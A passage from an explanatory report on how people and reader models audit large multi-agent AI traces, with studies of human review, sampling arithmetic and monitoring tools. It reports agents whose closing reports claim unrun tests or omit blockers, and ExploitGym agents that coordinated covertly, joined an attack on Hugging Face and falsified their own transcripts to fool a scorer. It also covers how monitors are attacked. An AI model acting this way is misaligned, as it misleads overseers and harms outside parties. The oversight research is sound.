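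"Knows" is a generous description, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so some of the gap may come from that training. After similar training, a program by Duan and colleagues that contains no language model found the right step in 37 per cent of Who&When's short logs. The probes scored between 37 and 48 per cent, though on a different split of the data. The activations may therefore add only modestly to what word patterns already reveal. The best commercial models also do slightly better from a prompt alone.

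### Checking an attribution by replay

Who&When's definition describes a rerun with the error corrected, but experts labelled the logs by judging what the correction would have done. EMFA likewise uses a model to reason about a hypothetical repair. Actually replaying the run gives stronger evidence. In the loan example, an investigator would restore the system to its state just before step 1, supply the right customer's account history, and let the agents continue.

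The investigator also needs reruns without the correction, to allow for chance. If the agents reject the loan in 10 of 100 uncorrected reruns and in 85 of 100 corrected ones, the wrong file was probably decisive. If they reject it in 70 of the uncorrected reruns, the original approval was mostly chance, and the wrong file explains much less.

A successful replay doesn't prove that the investigator has found the earliest decisive step, because correcting step 3 might also fix the decision. They would have to test earlier suspected steps too. A failed replay isn't conclusive either, since the agents may make a new mistake after the correction. The test also requires someone to know what the correct action would have been.

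So far, replay has produced modest gains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more logs out of 220. FAMAS, which repeats the whole task many times and looks for actions associated with failure, did better on Who&When's long logs. Wang and colleagues give its step accuracy as 41 per cent when it has the correct answer, compared with 29 per cent for CHIEF, but FAMAS also used about eight times as much text per log.

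### When nobody knows that a run failed

All these benchmarks start with a confirmed failure, which an auditor often doesn't have. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error message. For loan decisions, the outcome is also an unreliable sign of failure, because a borrower can default after a careful decision or repay in full after a careless one.

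*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests detection separately from attribution. Its detection score is the probability that a method rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. With finished traces, the best method scored 0.85 on a set of programming tasks but only 0.67 on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

Even a score of 0.85 would leave an auditor with many false alarms. A detector with that score might catch three-quarters of faulty decisions while wrongly flagging a quarter of sound ones. If 40 of the bank's 1,000 loan decisions were faulty, it would flag 30 of them along with 240 sound decisions, so only one alarm in nine would be genuine.

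The benchmarks also contain few of the failures that matter most for deliberation, such as agents dropping a sound objection because the majority disagreed. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agents that browse the web, handle data or edit code caused about half or more of the failures, and planning agents caused another 18 to 29 per cent. Recognising that a sound objection was dropped is a different task from finding a bad search, and there is no answer key for whether agent C should have accepted the explanation about the change of bank.

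Attribution tools are more useful for suggesting where to read than for assigning blame. On Who&When's short logs, which average about nine steps, the top three steps ranked by Duan and colleagues' program included the labelled mistake 78 per cent of the time. But the program always ranks some step first, so it would still flag three steps in the log of a sound loan decision.

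## Studies of people who read and rely on traces

Attribution tools can suggest which steps of a log to read, but a person still has to read them and judge whether anything is wrong. Most research on how people do this involves software developers or office workers checking a single agent's work.

### What builders of multi-agent systems want to see

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five worked in areas such as design and product management. They understood transparency in very different ways:

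| Meaning of transparency | What participants wanted to see |
|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | A plain statement of what it can't do |
| Finding faults | What each agent knew when it made a decision |
| Following how agents work together | A group chat to scroll through, or a diagram of how work passes between agents |
| Judging the output | Measures of bias, such as whether a system writes only about men |
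| Auditing | How an answer came about and which data the agents used |
| Reproducing results | Open code and models that others can run |

Some of these wishes conflict. Several participants thought developers need to see the inner workings but a summary is better for ordinary users. Naik and colleagues warn that such a summary may leave out information an auditor needs.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant, who thought that a company needs transparency before it can rely on a multi-agent system in the long run, but at first only wants proof that the system works. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, they can no longer record the inputs that agents received earlier.

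These interviews are good evidence of what builders at one company ask for. The researchers didn't give anyone a log to read, so the interviews can't show whether the participants would use the records they wanted.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. Most participants never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning text while it worked. They put more effort into agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, when they used four shortcuts:

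- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

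One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to the amount of material. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, which makes skimming less risky than it would be for a job that runs for days.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. This is a sensible check, and running the agents separately keeps one from influencing the other. But models trained on similar data can still make the same mistake.

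People may not describe their own habits accurately, so it helps to watch them. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers using Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that finds a particular spreadsheet and copies data from it. All four paid attention during planning. Once Cline started writing and running code, two of them looked away from the screen, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

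The study had four people, one task and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is or whether the amount of text caused it. Forgetting the number of functions is also harmless if the script works. Still, the engineers' attention dropped even though a researcher was in the room watching and had told them to take as much time as they needed.

### Better displays and higher confidence

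Laboratory studies can show more than interviews, because researchers can plant or select errors and count how many of them people miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They checked the work of the web-browsing agent described in *Magentic-UI* (2025).

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the agent's ordinary trace, which lists its plan and actions alongside summaries and screenshots. Many found the trace long and repetitive. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in five of ten, and comparing aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed,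 but none of them got the right answer.

The failed pizza order is a different kind of error. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The participant believed the trace. Reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped, because only checking the basket could reveal the error.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. Participants had to decide whether the agent's finished answer was correct.

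| Display | Correct verdicts when the answer was wrong | Correct verdicts when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had taken a reasonable approach. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly.

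For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the plain trace and four with the combined display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

| | Plain trace | New display |
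|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't state the counts, but these can be calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. The counts make the new display look worse than the percentages do. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the new display's two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people had rejected when using the plain trace. But participants who recognised a wrong answer were faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

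The rise in confidence is uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall effect easily includes zero. For people who accepted a wrong answer, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, which barely excludes zero. The study could also have been too small to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy.

One plausible reason the display might make people too confident is that the researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Suppose agent A had opened another customer's file, as in the earlier version of the loan example. A checklist based on its account would tick "missed payments explained", and the loan officer would have one less reason to open the file.

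Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger study. Their 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the tests supplied with it. The researchers told participants in advance that these tests covered only basic functions.

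Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden faults for which the study has results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. The share of faults they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, but their confidence hardly changed.

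Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but this doesn't prove that slower checking works better, because repairing a fault also takes time.

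Other tasks contained an obvious fault that made the tests fail. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after one of these tasks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. The second figure comes from just six people, so this effect still needs to be tested in further research.

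These participants were checking code rather than a trace, but the results matter for any rule that requires human approval. If the bank's policy is that a person must approve loans above $15,000, the log can show that a loan officer approved one, but not that the officer checked it properly. Asking how confident the officer felt would add little evidence of a proper check.

### What an agent's closing report leaves out

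Many people start with the agent's summary of what it did, rather than the trace. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that only the end result mattered, and several participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues opened the trace only if the final answer looked wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such closing reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The program that runs the agent writes the log, so the agent has no say in its wording. A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple matching rules and a model then linked each claim to at most one action in the log. The share left out is

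omission = 1 − (actions mentioned in the report / actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so reports mentioned about 9 per cent of the actions. The omissions are less serious than they sound. The median session had 59 actions and the median report only four claims, so a typical report couldn't have mentioned more than 7 per cent. A sentence such as "I read all the configuration files" counts as one action even if it covers twenty, and many of the missing actions were probably routine.

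More worryingly, a thin report gives almost no warning of trouble. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. No human readers took part, so the score measures what a report contains, not what a developer would understand from it.

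A report may also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

repair = (LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)) / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Its report is "I edited the file and ran the tests". The report shares two steps with the plan and one with the log, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

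The median score was zero, so reports did not generally share more steps with the plan than with the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards plans that the agent has abandoned. However, the correlation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because part of it results from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't share more steps with the plan than with the log. The score can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan.

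Some agents report work that their logs don't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but its log contains no command that would have done so. Nobody knows how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67 per cent of these claims and the human coder for only 36 per cent, so the researchers draw no conclusions from the model's figures. The human coder's figure can't be applied to all reports either, because the 99 claims were deliberately chosen to include a mix of verdicts.

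Leaving out a routine action matters less than leaving out a reason to doubt the result. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

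Test results like these show that a newer model's reports aren't necessarily more complete, though they don't measure how often the omissions happen in ordinary work. If agent A had failed to open the applicant's account history and had guessed at the change of bank, a closing report that left this out would look normal, and the failed lookup would appear only in the full trace.

### Reading a discussion among agents

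None of these studies tested people reading a discussion among several agents. Naik and colleagues interviewed people who had built multi-agent systems, but the interviewees only talked about those systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues apply their conclusions to multi-agent workflows, but their participants checked a list of steps rather than an exchange of arguments. The other studies concern coding agents.

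These results may or may not apply to discussions among agents. Readers who trust a reasonable-looking series of steps may also trust a reasonable-looking discussion, and a unanimous vote could reassure them further, as two agreeing agents reassured one developer. But a discussion can contain objections, which a list of one agent's actions usually lacks. A loan officer who reads Agent C's first message, for example, knows exactly what to check.

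An experiment could settle this by using decisions with a known right answer, such as the choice between two job candidates that Mansuri and colleagues gave their agents. Half of the decisions shown would be wrong. Some people would see only the agents' decision, others a summary, and others the whole transcript. If readers of the transcript caught no more wrong decisions but felt surer of their verdicts, publishing the agents' discussion would have made human review worse.

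## Reading very large traces by sampling and with models

A person can read the bank's nine messages in about a minute but would need months to read the full record of some recent multi-agent runs. Auditors of those runs have to read selected parts or have a language model read for them. Simple arithmetic shows how much each method is likely to miss.

### How large the records get

One of the largest documented exchanges between AI agents happened by accident, after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in roughly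 five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also received about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning text of one agent run, and found all of them extremely long.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a more orderly run. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research question about detecting harmful changes in data and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. It handed work to sub-agents 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in the sub-agents' work, which an auditor who read only the main agent's output would miss.

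| Record | Agents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's loan discussion | 3 | 9 messages |
| Longest log in Who&When (2025) | 5 | 130 steps |
| Research run (2026) | 1 main agent and 79 sub-agent deployments | About 13 million tokens |
| ExploitGym message board (2026) | About 1,200 | Over 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts |

A token averages about 0.75 English words, and many people read about 250 words a minute. At that rate, ten million tokens would take 500 hours to read, or more than twelve working weeks. The research run would take about 650 hours to read. These estimates are rough because code and tables contain fewer words per token, but people read them more slowly.

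METR's investigation had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. If each had worked ten hours a day, together they would have had 180 hours, or about nine seconds per message if they read no transcripts.

The number of possible influences grows faster than the number of messages. In a fully connected discussion, n agents write n messages per round, but each message goes to n − 1 readers, which makes n(n − 1) deliveries.

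| Agents | Messages per round | Deliveries per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 210 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

An auditor can learn what 100 agents wrote in a round by reading 100 messages. It is harder to learn why one agent changed its vote, because that round alone contains 99 messages from other agents, and any combination of them could have influenced the change.

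### What a random sample can find

Suppose one message in 10,000 matters to an audit, perhaps because it contains the false claim that misled the other agents. If an auditor reads n messages at random from a very large log, the chance of finding at least one that matters is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one message in 10,000 matters, an auditor who reads 300 messages at random has about a 3 per cent chance of finding one that does. A 95 per cent chance requires reading about 30,000 messages, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each. If the whole log contains 10,000 messages and only one matters, the auditor has to read 9,500 of them for the same chance.

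The auditor also has to recognise the message when they reach it. If readers recognise only half of the messages that matter, the 30,000 becomes 60,000. Assuming half isn't especially pessimistic, since participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

A sample that contains no messages that matter is weak reassurance. If none of 300 randomly chosen messages matters, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the whole log does. A log of a million messages could still contain almost 10,000 that matter.

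Random samples are much better for measuring common events. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents from the ExploitGym incident and found that nine had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 15 to 49 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, but it's enough to establish that the coordinator's influence was widespread.

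Auditors sampling a deliberation should usually sample whole decisions rather than single messages. Agent C's final "approve" looks unremarkable unless the reader sees its two earlier rejections. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest reading a few turns before and after a moment of interest, which would be enough for the loan decision. In a longer discussion, the message that explains a vote may be hundreds of turns away, and the auditor would have to follow the parent links to find it.

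### Choosing what to read

An auditor can improve the odds of finding problems by choosing which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from both successes and failures, from short and long transcripts, and from runs that hit an error or a limit. They also recommend checking runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

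The bank's auditor could similarly select loans where the only dissenter switched sides in the last round, where an agent's public and private answers differed, or where a tool call failed before the vote. The loan discussion would meet the first condition.

Dubois and colleagues also advise reading more of any category that is rare but important. This gives a misleading overall rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose 5 per cent of loan discussions contain a last-round switch, and the auditor reads 200 discussions with a switch and 200 without. If 20 of the first group and 2 of the second turn out to be faulty, the combined figure is 22 out of 400, or 5.5 per cent. But the rate for all loans is

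(0.05 × 10%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.45%

The uncorrected figure is nearly four times too high.

A more serious weakness of targeted sampling is that it finds only what someone thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues give an example from their work on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were scoring lower than expected, and a few transcripts showed that some had refused steps as too dangerous. To see how common this was, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others because models phrased them in many different ways, which the researchers discovered only by reading transcripts themselves.

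Reading only the loans where an agent changed its position in the last round would miss every loan where all three agents overlooked the same risk and agreed from the start. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the reading time on random cases, even though they are unlikely to include a particular rare event.

Removing runs before the search begins can also create blind spots. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs, which is reasonable when checking whether a benchmark works. An auditor looking for misconduct should keep them, since a run that crashed or that someone stopped may be the one worth reading. In the ExploitGym incident, many agents' runs cut off early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

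### How a model reads a collection of traces

Reader models are language models that search, label or summarise logs for a person. They can cover far more text than any sample, but they can process only a limited amount at once, so software first splits the collection into parts, such as one agent's run or one decision. Any split can separate a cause from its effect. For example, if agent A opens the wrong customer's file in one part and agent C relies on that file in another, neither part looks wrong by itself.

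The software can then label the parts. Transect, from the UK AI Security Institute, numbers every agent output in order. Its "structural" scanners are ordinary programs that extract recorded facts, such as messages from the human operator and the points where the system compressed an agent's history. Its "judged" scanners use language models to sort the agent's activities into categories the analyst defined in advance. In the research run, the labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A reader could easily miss this in a polished final paper and wouldn't see it from a random page of the trace.

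Transect labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that a sub-agent may have done something else. If the main agent told a sub-agent to check a result and the sub-agent only repeated it, the label would still suggest that a check had taken place.

Another approach is to summarise each part of the trace, then summarise the summaries until one page remains. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the details that matter, three layers keep about 73 per cent. Summaries also tend to omit rare details, so a single dissenting message may disappear in the first layer.

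A system described by Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, avoids relying on one overall summary. It looks for patterns in four steps:

1. "Scouts", which are language-model agents, examine a sample of traces and propose patterns that might explain successes or failures.
2. A coordinating agent chooses which proposals to pursue.
3. "Investigators" each test one proposal against every trace and mark it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
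4. The coordinator writes a report on the confirmed patterns, with the share of traces that show each one and references to examples.

For example, on an exam of expert-level questions, 94 of the 112 wrong answers where the agent had used Python came from code that ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly. Someone who had read five of these traces might suspect the pattern but couldn't tell how common it was.

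The investigators read everything, but they test only what the scouts propose. If a pattern appears in 1 per cent of traces and the scouts read 50 at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50 contains it. The scouts may still find it by searching the traces by keyword or by similarity of meaning, but they would need some idea of what to search for.

Manglik and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and AI company, tested their system, Insights Generator, by asking experts to read a report on an agent's traces and then improve the program around the agent. With reports from Insights Generator, the agents' scores rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative. This is stronger evidence than a rating of the reports, because a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to lead to a repair that works. However, the test rewards finding frequent, fixable faults, whereas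 an auditor may be looking for one message that changed one decision.

Docent is a more interactive tool, which Manglik and colleagues describe as using language models to summarise, cluster and search transcripts for human review. It suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask, but two auditors may ask different questions and reach different conclusions from the same log. Transect reduces this problem by having the analyst fix the categories and settings in a file that others can reuse, though fixed categories are more likely to miss something unexpected.

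### Links from a claim to its evidence

All these tools are more useful when they lead the reader back to the original text. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph for this purpose. The bottom layer holds the original records of messages, tool calls and results. In the layers above, a language model groups the records into units of work and then into phases, and draws labelled arrows between them. An arrow can mean, for example, that a step used a file, produced a result, supported a claim or checked an earlier step.

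In the loan discussion, the auditor could start from the claim that a change of bank explains the missed payments. A "supports" arrow would lead back to the account history, and a "produces" arrow to the query that retrieved it. If no "checked_by" arrow led from the account history to a later step, the auditor would see that apparently nobody had confirmed the history belonged to the right customer. A chronological log contains the same information, but the reader has to notice that the check is missing.

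Some of LEDGER's layers are more trustworthy than others. An ordinary program extracts the original records, so they are as reliable as the log. The groups and arrows are a language model's interpretation, so an auditor still has to open the evidence behind a "supports" arrow and judge whether it supports the claim. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task. These two examples show how the graph could help a reviewer, but they are too few to show how often its arrows are wrong.

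### Why most alarms are false

Reader models are often most useful for flagging messages that a person should look at. As with the detector of faulty loan decisions, most flags will be false alarms, and the rarer the messages that matter, the larger that share becomes. Suppose a log contains a million messages, of which 100 matter. A model flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

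- 90 per cent of 100 is 90 correct flags.
- 1 per cent of 999,900 is 9,999 false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct is 90/(90 + 9,999), or 0.9 per cent. A reviewer would look at about 112 flags for every message that matters.

Such a model would still be useful. A person spending 30 seconds on each message could review the flags in 84 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the whole log, and the flags include 90 of the 100 messages that matter. But a person who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may not look carefully at the next flag. A system that acted on flags automatically would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

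Half of the flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 11,000. Another option is to have a second model check the first model's flags, which works less well if the two models make the same mistakes. In the table, the second model also accepts 90 per cent of the correct flags.

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
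| Second model, with independent errors at the same 1% rate | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second model, which accepts half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The second check solves most of the problem if the models' errors are independent, but it helps little and loses nine messages that mattered if the models share many errors. Two copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to be closer to the last row than to the row above it.

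### Checking the reader model

The usual way to measure a reader model's accuracy is to compare its labels with a person's. This makes false alarms easier to measure than missed cases. If people review 300 random flags from the example above, they will find about three that are correct, and the auditor will know that most of the other flags are false too.

Missed messages are much harder to count. The model in the example misses ten messages among about 990,000 that it did not flag. A random sample of 300 of those would almost certainly contain none of the ten, and would almost certainly contain no missed messages even if there were 50. The auditor instead needs a set of known examples. If the model finds 18 out of 20, its estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 per cent. The auditor can plant more examples, but a model may detect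 planted messages more easily than natural ones, as happened with planted errors in failure attribution.

Human labels can be wrong too. METR's investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred on the message board, referred to a phase of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. Any labels based on the first reading would have been wrong, and a reader model that matched them would have looked accurate. The investigators also found their classifier especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the benchmark's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories in one of their charts, which is often the honest choice when a model can't separate narrow categories.

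Some tools report how often a model gives the same label twice, or how often several models agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that neither figure shows that a label is correct. If every model treats a polite, well-organised message as evidence of careful work, they will agree on the label even if the work was careless.

Manglik and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they used Claude Opus 4.6 to rate reports written by systems that also ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They repeated the ratings with GPT-5.4, which ranked the systems similarly. On three benchmarks, the correlations between the two models' rankings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 (1 means identical rankings). The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's biases, but both models could still be biased toward, say, detailed reports.

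Shared errors matter most when the reader model resembles the agents it checks. This resemblance is common, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes. If agent C's model too readily accepts the change of bank as an explanation, a reader built on the same model probably will too.

Agents may also tailor what they write to whoever will read it. In the ExploitGym incident, agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers, so they researched ways to falsify, edit or delete those transcripts. Some made the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. A reader model searching those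 passages for suspicious commands would have been given the false commands instead of the real ones. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that transcripts should be treated as untrusted input and that the systems that record and display them need the same protection as other security-critical software.

If the bank uses a second model to check the reader model, someone has to check the second model, and so on. For messages the reader model flags, links to the source text end this regress, because a person can open the passage and decide without trusting any model. Links don't help with messages the reader model misses, because it gives no link for those.

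Attacking a monitor is a better way to find out what it misses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October it reported a three-week test of OpenAI's system by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found vulnerabilities that the developers hadn't noticed, but neither measured how often the monitors fail in ordinary use.

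A log of the reading model's own work helps with smaller mistakes. LEDGER records the model calls that built its graph, so a reviewer who finds a gap can check whether the agent skipped a step or LEDGER left it out of the graph. The log adds more text, but reviewers need to read it only when something looks wrong.

### Storage and privacy

Storing the text is easy compared with reading it. Ten million tokens take up about 40 megabytes, less than many short videos. Storing every prompt in full takes far more space, because each message is copied into many prompts. If 100 fully connected agents each write 200 words in a round, the messages total 20,000 words, but the copies in the agents' next prompts total almost two million. A program can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages went into each prompt and in what order. It can also store a fingerprint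 of each finished prompt so that an auditor can check a rebuilt copy.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with a thorough audit. Dubois and colleagues include removing sensitive and personal information as a step in preparing logs for analysis. In the loan example, a program might replace every name with a code before a reader model processes the log. But in one version of the example, agent A mistakenly opened the file of another customer with the same name. If both customers received the same code, the redacted log would hide this error. To prevent that, the program would have to base its codes on account numbers instead of names.

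### What outside investigators ask for

Most people who might want to read these records can't get them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to let outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions.

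METR set out in July 2026 what investigators would need after an incident. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, its requests include:

- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run prompt-based classifiers over training data, to estimate how often similar incidents happened during training

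For an even more thorough investigation, METR would like experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour. These requests are for much more than a log. By running the models, investigators can change an input to test causes, as the bank would do with agent A's remark. Classifying training data brings back the false-alarm problem, probably on a much larger scale.

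METR's three investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running models in their investigation at OpenAI, which also let them send requests at unusually high rates. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant communication. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps.

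Readers of the published report see much less than the investigators did. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR took no payment from OpenAI and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

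Access has since widened. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Employee-level access matters for very large records because an investigator who sees only the files a company selects can't search for the ones it left out.
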